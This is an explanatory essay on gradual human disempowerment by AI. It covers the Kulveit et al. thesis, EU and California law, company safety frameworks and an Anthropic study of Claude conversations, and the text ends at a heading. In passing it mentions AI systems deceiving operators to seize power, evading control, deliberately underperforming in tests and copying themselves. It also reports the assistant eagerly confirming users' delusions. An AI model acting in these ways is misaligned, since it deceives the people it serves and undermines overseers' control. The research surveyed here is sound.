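# Why no institution is responsible for gradual human disempowerment by AI

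## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would it mean to own it?

Gradual disempowerment is a possible lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that would happen as artificial intelligence (AI) replaced people in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

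Work on catastrophic AI risk had until then dealt mostly with two dangers. Someone might deliberately misuse AI, for a cyberattack or a new bioweapon, or an AI system with its own goals might suddenly seize power, perhaps after deceiving the people who run it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which neither happens. AI systems improve gradually, and companies, ministries and individuals hand more work to them because they do it better or at lower cost. Each handover is an act of delegation, in which an AI system takes over a task or decision from a person. They argue that enough delegation could leave people unable to steer the institutions they live under. They class that outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

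### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the view that governments, markets and other large societal systems are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning that these systems on the whole reward and produce what people want. They borrow the term "alignment" from AI research, where it means the match between an AI system's behaviour and the intentions of its designers or users. The alignment of societal systems with people is neither automatic nor inherent.

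The second claim is that institutions are kept aligned with human interests in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for human work and cooperation. A government funded by taxes on wages loses revenue when workers are sick or badly schooled, so it has a reason to look after its population even if no minister cares about them and no election is near. People tend to overlook this support, the paper suggests, because no society has ever been without it. States have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, yet even the worst of them relied on people. That reliance gave people some influence and meant that a system which failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

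The third claim is that both supports weaken as AI takes over the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. Explicit alignment weakens too, because consumers' choices count for less when they have no wages to spend. By this reasoning, the danger comes mainly from automation, where AI replaces a person at a task, and much less from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it.

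Markets and governments already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. The fourth claim is that AI systems would make this worse by following those incentives more effectively than human staff do. The fifth is that the economy, culture and the state depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. The sixth is that if all three drift in the same direction, people are likely to end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

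That last condition has two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off, perhaps better off than anyone alive today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs. The paper treats a slide from relative to absolute disempowerment as a real possibility, because human life uses large amounts of land, energy and other resources, and people without influence could not defend their claim to them.

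Competition drives the whole process, so no participant has to want the final result. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business to a firm that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, cultural production and even social life. They argue that those who resist this pressure will eventually give way to those who don't.

"Gradual Disempowerment" therefore holds that aligning each AI system with its user would not be enough. If every system faithfully did what its operator asked, a manager who asked for lower costs would get them, and a finance minister who asked for a cheaper tax office would get one, but both institutions would need fewer people. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, made the same point to Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. He also put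 the probability of "doom" by 2100, broadly defined as the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure is his own judgement, and the paper gives no probability.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that discussions of "loss of control" are usually about controlling the AI system, but people care about controlling outcomes, such as having a reliable food supply. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A society could lose that ability even if every AI system in it stayed obedient and none gained control in its place.

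But people can delegate decisions without being disempowered. They have always handed decisions to doctors, civil servants and fund managers while keeping the means to change the instructions or dismiss the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. This definition is useful because it distinguishes a society that uses a great deal of AI from one that can no longer change how it uses AI. It also makes the condition hard to confirm, since nobody can know that a loss is permanent while it is still under way.

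### Forerunners and present standing

Parts of the thesis predate the term "gradual disempowerment." In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow-rolling catastrophe in which AI gets better and better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or reported satisfaction, until human intentions no longer set society's course. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable, with a separate category for harms from a diffuse collection of creators, none of whom is uniquely accountable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the erosion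 itself can be the catastrophe, without a triggering event.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) fairly describes the 2025 paper as a scenario without a timetable and without evidence that a society-wide loss of control has occurred. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts of both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, and notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Other critics doubt that people would lose control of institutions so long as they can vote and spend money.

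The risk is disputed, but in late 2026 it still appeared to be one that nobody was dealing with. The paper's website states that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of…* (October 2026), CBS News reported researchers' view that the time to prepare was now, and one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". A month later, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounted a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who considered permanent human disempowerment under a benevolent AI undesirable but unavoidable. After living in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo found this way of thinking common there. This is one person's impression rather than survey evidence, but it suggests that some of the people closest to the technology do not think it is anyone's job to prevent this outcome.

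### Why the risk is hard to assign

Most institutions that manage danger start from something that someone did, but in gradual disempowerment there may be no such person. Critch and Russell point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No single firm had caused it. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but that might be harder with more capable and widespread systems. Their longer example is a fictional "production web", in which nobody decides to hand over the economy. Companies adopt software that helps managers, the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, slower rivals fail, and a group of automated firms ends up trading mainly with one another.

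There would also be no event to investigate. Christiano warned that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Even the outward signs of a transfer of power could be missing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines the world of about 2049, describes people who keep their voting rights and formal authority after actual power has moved to automated processes. Some definitions of catastrophe would exclude such a case. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the term for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum.

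The individual steps are mostly lawful and often welcome. In the production-web story, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and many of the workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Christiano also expected people to get richer for a while, and thought the forces at work would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. An official who blocked one of these steps would visibly harm a particular firm or group of patients, but couldn't identify anyone the decision had saved.

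The harm would be visible only in the aggregate. Critch and Russell compare it with lead in food. The amount in any one meal is imperceptible, but small doses add up to mental health problems and, on a large enough scale, damage the institutions that depend on healthy people. The comparison gives some ground for optimism because it shows that a diffuse harm can have an owner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owns the problem of lead in food, and it tests and classifies food and makes shops keep legible records. But chemists can measure lead in a meal and doctors know what it does to the body, whereas influence over institutions has no agreed unit and no one has established how much delegation is too much.

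Researchers call this kind of danger a structural risk, meaning one that arises from how incentives and institutions interact rather than from one actor's misuse or one system's malfunction.

### What an owner would need

An institution owns a risk, in the demanding sense that matters here, if it passes four tests.

An institution that owns gradual disempowerment needs a remit, meaning that a law or its own charter charges it with handling the problem. Many institutions can take an interest in the subject and hold a workshop on it, but a remit obliges an institution to return to it after public attention has gone elsewhere. This is important because the process may take decades.

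An institution that owned this risk would need enough information to follow it over time. Accident reports would not be enough, since gradual disempowerment may produce no accidents. The owner would have to track, across many firms and departments, how much people have delegated to AI and whether they can still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, such as AI's share of economic output, which can be measured regularly as signs of something nobody can measure directly. EconoTimes notes that they leave open what level of an indicator should prompt action.

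An institution that owns the problem needs the power to act or to make others respond. The power to ban or tax a use of AI would count, and so would a weaker power, such as the right to put a finding to a minister who must answer it in public within a fixed time. The ability to publish reports is not enough if everyone is free to ignore them.

Finally, it needs accountability. Somebody must answer for failure, such as a director whom parliament can summon and dismiss, or an agency that citizens can take to court. Accountability is the requirement most easily lost when responsibility is spread out. *No One to Blame* (2026), which identifies nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI breaks down, describes how sharing responsibility among several roles, teams or levels of an organisation can leave no single actor answerable for a bad outcome. The same can happen when oversight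 is divided among institutions. If the labour ministry watches jobs, the competition authority watches markets and the electoral commission watches campaigns, each may do its work well, and none will have failed, even if people lose influence overall.

Ownership can take three forms. A monitor measures and publishes, as a national statistics office does. An adviser interprets the evidence and recommends action to someone with the authority to take it. Britain's Climate Change Committee does this, and the government must by law respond to its progress reports. A regulator, such as the FDA, makes or enforces binding rules. Measuring a trend is reasonable even for someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely, but restricting lawful and useful products requires much stronger evidence that it is real. Monitors and advisers pass the test of power only if somebody has a duty to respond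 to them. A regulator can act directly, but only on matters its founding law covers.

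## Why does no regulator's remit cover it?

The European Union and California have both passed laws about large-scale risks from AI, but neither has given a regulator the job of tracking or limiting how much a society depends on AI. This is mostly because a regulator can normally act only when it can identify a harm that the law names, a company or public body that the law binds, and a causal link between them. All three would be hard to establish for gradual disempowerment, because it would result from the lawful decisions of thousands of organisations.

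Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examined British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's rules on AI. They found that regulators assume a firm can predict the risks of its activity, control them and explain what went wrong. That assumption is already less reliable for autonomous AI, because no company in the chain from developer to user fully understands how the system works. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned in its Mills Review (2026) that it might be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision made by AI. But gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of cases in which an AI does what its user wanted and expected, and Reed and colleagues write that there is "clearly no regulatory difficulty" in such cases.

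### The EU AI Act

The first article of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes democracy among the things the Act protects (reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). This statement of purpose helps courts interpret the Act, but regulators get their powers from later articles, which are narrower.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The system may cause the harm "directly or indirectly", but something must first go wrong in a particular system, so the definition doesn't cover a bank that lawfully replaces its loan officers with AI.

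Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, or because its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as justice or education (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). *Article 26* (European Commission edition) requires "deployers", the organisations that use these systems, to monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. They must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities.

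These are substantial safeguards against careless delegation, but they apply to one system at a time. An employer can meet its duties under Article 26 for each of forty systems without anyone having to count how many decisions people no longer make. The human overseer may also matter less over time. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people stop exercising independent judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests.

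Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach "artifact-centric" because lawmakers built it around individual models and systems. They argue that it will probably miss risks that arise only when AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, operate in the real world. They add that responsibility is spread across many parties and that regulators check only intermittently. Even the duties for single systems are not yet in force. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

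The EU AI Act comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment in its definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on "the society as a whole". Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds effects on democratic processes and economic security. On their own, these phrases would cover a general loss of human influence, but the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

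Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that large-scale manipulation or discrimination can do as much damage when it comes from a less advanced model. They add that research on systemic risk in finance focuses much more on how institutions interact than on the properties of any one of them. Their objection is especially strong for gradual disempowerment. A lawyer could argue that the ability to replace a whole claims department, for example, first appears in the most advanced models and is therefore specific to them. But once ordinary models had the same ability, the risk would no longer fit the definition, even though this is when most organisations would start to use it.

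### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in what the Act leaves vague. It is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to meet their duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
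- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers

Gradual disempowerment does not fit well under loss of control, which concerns control over a model. Every model might still have a working off switch, even if the organisations using it depended on it too much to turn it off. Harmful manipulation does not fit well either, since a newspaper could let AI write all its articles without distorting anyone's beliefs.

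The four risks are a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers following the Code should identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Examples in an appendix include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. A developer could therefore add gradual disempowerment to its own list, and parts of the Code would support this. Signatories should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks. The Code treats irreversible risks as more serious, and it lists the number of business users and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk. It also treats fast-moving risks as more serious, which weakens the case for including a slow process but does not rule it out.

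But the developer writes this additional list, and has little reason to include a risk that it cannot test for in a laboratory and would not cause alone. The remedy also suits this risk poorly. A signatory that finds its model's risks unacceptable must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards. If companies across the economy are replacing staff with several competing models, withdrawing one mostly sends customers to the others.

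The choice of four risks was controversial. Fortune (2025) traced how the treatment of threats to democracy changed between drafts. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second no longer mentioned disinformation specifically but kept large-scale manipulation that endangered fundamental rights or democratic values. The third moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that this undercut the Act, and several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed. They thought the drafters had confused the test for which models the law covers with the list of risks that the makers of those models must assess.

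Under the final text, signatories must consider the wider risks when they draw up their own lists, but only the original four are compulsory for everyone. Giving the critics everything they wanted would have helped with election interference, discrimination and illegal content, which all have identifiable victims and usually an identifiable source. It would not have made anyone responsible for a loss of human influence that happens through accurate, lawful and popular uses of AI.

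### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (2022), an older EU law, comes closer in one respect. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce four kinds of systemic risk, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Hacker and colleagues think that this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. It starts from effects on society, and platforms must examine their effects even when nothing has malfunctioned.

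The duty covers only very large platforms and search engines, and each company assesses its own service. The law doesn't cover a ministry that automates its correspondence or a regional newspaper. It also shows how hard it is to regulate an effect that nobody has defined precisely. Hacker and colleagues report criticism that the list of risks is open-ended, which leaves its meaning to be settled by political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. They also describe what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each model a systemic risk legitimately but get incompatible results, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to resolve the disagreement. A duty to protect "human influence" would have the same problem.

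Hacker and colleagues propose a broader framework that includes risks from building AI into government, finance and law enforcement. This is close to the political and economic parts of gradual disempowerment. But their example is predictive policing that entrenches past discrimination, and a court could recognise the people it harms.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", a term that the law defines in detail. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially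 contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
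- evades the control of its developer or user

Gradual disempowerment meets almost none of these conditions. It might involve no deaths, no crime and no model acting against instructions. A billion dollars in wages lost through thousands of separate layoffs would not arise from a single incident.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier version of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" but required more than 100 casualties. A California Assembly committee analysis gives the same threshold. The final law halved that number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". The dropped words might have covered harm that built up over months, such as a long campaign of automated fraud. But the earlier version still required a dangerous capability in one developer's model, so it would not have covered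 the combined effect of many harmless models.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies it covers. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", and no one else has a duty to regularly reconsider which harms the law should cover.

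### Four decisions in one region

Suppose that within a few years, in one region of an EU country, the main bank lets AI decide on loans, the largest employers let it choose whom to hire, the council uses it to decide benefit claims, and the local newspaper has it write most articles. Each organisation saves money and makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose also that the postponed parts of the AI Act already apply.

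| Decision handed to AI | Who could act | What would justify action |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Financial supervisor, market surveillance authority, courts | Poor internal controls, a faulty system, discrimination |
| Hiring | Market surveillance authority, courts, unions | A faulty system, discrimination, failure to inform workers |
| Benefits | Market surveillance authority, courts | An unregistered or faulty system, an unlawful refusal |
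| News articles | Authority enforcing transparency rules | A missing AI label where the law requires one |
| All four together | No regulator | None in these laws |

The bank and the council must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using their AI systems. Under Article 26, the bank meets its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. The council must check that its system is in the EU database. The newspaper has the lightest obligations. It must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

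People have the most room to resist at the hiring step. The amended Act (version compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) allows member states to adopt rules that protect workers better and to encourage collective agreements on employers' use of AI. A strong union could therefore slow automation at one firm or in one industry, but it would have no say over the bank or the newspaper.

A resident might be refused a loan, a job and a benefit, and receive three notices that AI was involved. If all three decisions were correct, she has nothing to challenge. But her region might also have lost the loan officers who knew its businesses, the caseworkers who might have noticed a rule producing absurd results, and the reporters who would have looked into a complaint about the council. If the benefits system deteriorated the following year, fewer people could find out, and fewer still could do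 the work themselves while someone repaired it. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another is about connections like these. The financial supervisor would have a file on the bank, and the market surveillance authority might have files on the three systems, but neither would have a reason to study the connections between them.

Other laws would not fill the gap. No single incident would meet California's definition. The four organisations may use models from four developers, some too small for the Code to matter. The Digital Services Act would apply if residents read the news through a very large platform, but the platform would assess only its own effect on public debate.

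Better oversight of each task would not solve this problem. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues cite, creates a certification scheme for self-driving vehicles and their operators that includes, in effect, a driving test for the vehicle. This is a sensible way to find out whether a machine can safely take over driving. But even if every bus in the region passed, regulators would not learn from the tests how the region had changed once machines did most of its work.

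The national parliament answers to voters and could pass one law covering all four developments. But it has no duty to look for the pattern, and no agency has a duty to report it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Of existing public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute perhaps comes closest to being responsible for addressing gradual disempowerment. The British government founded it in 2023 to test advanced AI models. It also studies AI's effects on society, and since 2024 it has funded outside research on "systemic AI safety", which covers the institutions and infrastructure that use AI as well as the models. A study of the four organisations in the regional example would fit this grants programme well.

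When the Code appeared, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement praising the British institute for recruiting leading technical experts through higher pay, faster hiring and direct approaches to candidates. They said the staff of the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, were excellent but constantly had urgent deadlines to meet. As a result, it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work.

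The experts also observed that Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. It can study a loss of human influence and publish what it finds, but it would have only some of the relevant information, and ministers don't have to respond. Its interest in society is not a lasting remit either, because the government can change its priorities. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and gave more weight to crime and national security.

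### The case for narrow remits

Legislators have good reasons to keep remits narrow. People need to know in advance what the law requires of them. A newspaper editor can find out whether an article needs an AI label, but not whether her paper's use of AI has pushed the whole region into relying on AI too much, since that depends partly on what local banks and councils have done. A judge reviewing a ban would also need a standard for deciding whether the regulator was right, and there is no agreed measure of human influence.

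A broad remit could also be dangerous. An agency empowered to protect society's influence over its institutions might tell newspapers how to write and elected councils how to govern, reducing the influence it was meant to protect. Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's constitutional concern that even the existing EU rules on systemic risk grant broad political discretion with little democratic basis.

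Broad remits are also likely to overlap. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, justified the 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly as a way to avoid duplicated supervision and conflicting interpretations. The experts who drafted the safety chapter likewise wanted its obligations to cover only about 5 to 15 companies and only risks specific to the most capable models.

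These arguments are strong against a regulator that could ban uses of AI because of their combined effect, but much weaker against a body that only monitors or advises. Finance already has such a body. After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches the financial system as a whole while other authorities supervise individual banks. The Board cannot give orders, but it issues warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must either act on it or explain why they have not. Its founding law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. This is hardly more precise than "the society as a whole", but the Board can work with it because economists have reasonably good measures of debt and of the links between banks, and because everyone recognises a financial crash. An equivalent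 body for gradual disempowerment would at first lack both comparable measures and an event that everyone recognises.

### Do crises crowd out slow problems?

Narrow laws may not be the only obstacle. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that institutions consistently move money, investigators and analysts from slow structural problems to visible crises. Prevention specialists leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work, and eventually the institution can no longer plan ahead. In the paper's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

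The simulations are weak evidence about real institutions. They show what would happen if these mechanisms worked as the model assumes, and the paper has no data on how governments have divided their resources. The drafters' account of the AI Office is more useful, because it describes capable people whose deadlines leave them no time to look ahead, but it covers only one new, understaffed office. The same experts wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and a larger unit might have had time both to meet its deadlines and to look ahead.

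The history of financial regulation gives the claim mixed support. Systemic risk became central to EU financial law only after 2008, when the damage was obvious. But Hacker and colleagues also describe how an official report brought the idea into policy in 1990, and how the EU adopted a directive in 1998 to reduce the risk that one failure in a payment system would lead to others. Officials can therefore address a hidden structural problem before it causes a disaster, at least when specialists understand how it works and can propose a specific fix.

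If crises do set the agenda, gradual disempowerment may never lead to a new agency, because it may never cause a crisis. *Policy myopia* recommends constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which only a supermajority could change. That would protect long-term work from the next emergency, but legislators would still have to define what the protected agency should prevent.

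## Why do AI companies' safety teams not cover it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams whose findings can delay a new model. The teams work mainly from frontier safety frameworks, published policies that name dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each and describe the safeguards a model needs once it passes a threshold. None of the three frameworks names a general loss of human influence.

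The omission also matters outside the companies, because such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The laws' lists of risks are therefore not independent of the companies' lists.

### What the frameworks name

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers five areas.

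| Developer | What the framework names | What triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A model's abilities, or the way people use it, pass a threshold |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI that improves AI | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development too |
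| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |

OpenAI says it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment would be severe, and a permanent loss of influence is irremediable by definition, so its slowness does not rule it out. It most clearly fails the requirement to be measurable. OpenAI has a second list for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, and its staff are still working out how these would cause harm and how to test for them. That list includes AI that deliberately underperforms in tests and AI that copies itself without permission, but not a loss of human influence.

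Persuasion was the closest risk to gradual disempowerment that OpenAI's safety framework tracked, and OpenAI moved it out of the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Neither change brought gradual disempowerment into a framework, but the contrast shows how much the choice of risks depends on each company's judgement.

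Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is broad enough to include it. One of the policy's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and later in governments. But reliance counts under this threshold only because it gives an AI system the chance to do damage, so a ministry that depended completely on an AI that never sabotaged anything would not be a concern.

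The threshold for automated research measures something closer to replacement. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A company can evidently define a threshold for replacing people in its own workplace, where it can see what everyone does. But Anthropic worries that AI would then advance too fast for anyone to manage the other dangers, and the threshold does not address what happens to the influence of the people replaced.

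### Why the tests cannot show total delegation

OpenAI publishes its safety findings with each major model release, which suits the risks it tracks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check for this ability with one model and a set of computers. If they find it, the company can add safeguards or hold the model back.

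Anthropic has partly moved away from judging one model at a time. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings and argues for a series of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These reports cover much more than a test before a single release does, but they still cover only one company's models.

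Two societies could delegate different amounts to the same model, depending on prices, laws, competition and managers' decisions about staff. One country might use the model to draft letters that officials rewrite, while another lets it decide who gets housing, even though the model's test scores are the same in both. Almost all of this delegation happens after the safety team runs its tests, and its effects are spread across the customers of many developers.

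Even added together, developers' own assessments could miss most of the delegation to AI. Suppose organisations in one country have handed 60% of some type of decision to AI, and four developers have equal shares of the market, so each developer's models make 15% of all decisions of that type. If one developer withdrew and nine-tenths of its share moved to the other three, delegation would fall only from 60% to 58.5%. Each developer could truthfully report that its products added 1.5 percentage points, and the four reports together would account for only 6 of the 60 points.

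Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. Its policy allows the reasoning to be applied to catastrophic risks, but the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report if the reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, however small its own contribution. To keep that promise for delegation, it would need a figure for delegation across the whole economy, which no developer can get from its own records.

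Good test results could even speed up disempowerment. A bank has reason to keep loan officers as long as its AI sometimes invents facts or ignores instructions. A safety team that fixes those faults is doing its job, but it also removes one of the bank's reasons for keeping people.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

AI companies do study what their products do to people. In the most relevant example from Anthropic, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain are listed as Anthropic staff. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

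The study concerns what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. The researchers could rarely see a user's real values in a transcript, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. They looked for three forms of it:

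- reality distortion, where the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion
- value judgement distortion, where the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner

They also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: seeing the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it and being personally vulnerable.

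To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every form and condition in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised the behaviour it found, and the researchers grouped similar summaries. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have reached the larger one.

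Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

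Rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The AI seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed too eagerly with users' existing beliefs, including that intelligence agencies were following them. Some users asked the AI for word-for-word messages to send to a partner or relative, and a few later told it they regretted sending them.

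Signs of actual harm were less common. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to tell it.

The researchers tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, which a release alone would not explain. Rates also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift toward those subjects could be only part of the explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or better models may have given them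 fewer simple errors to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more highly than average. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but still above average where they had apparently come to believe something false. Developers use human ratings to build "preference models", which score an AI's answers so that it can be trained to give the kind that score highly. In a test of one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an AI into disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. Ordinary training would therefore not necessarily make the problem worse, but there is little reason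 to expect it to fix it.

### What a study of individuals leaves out

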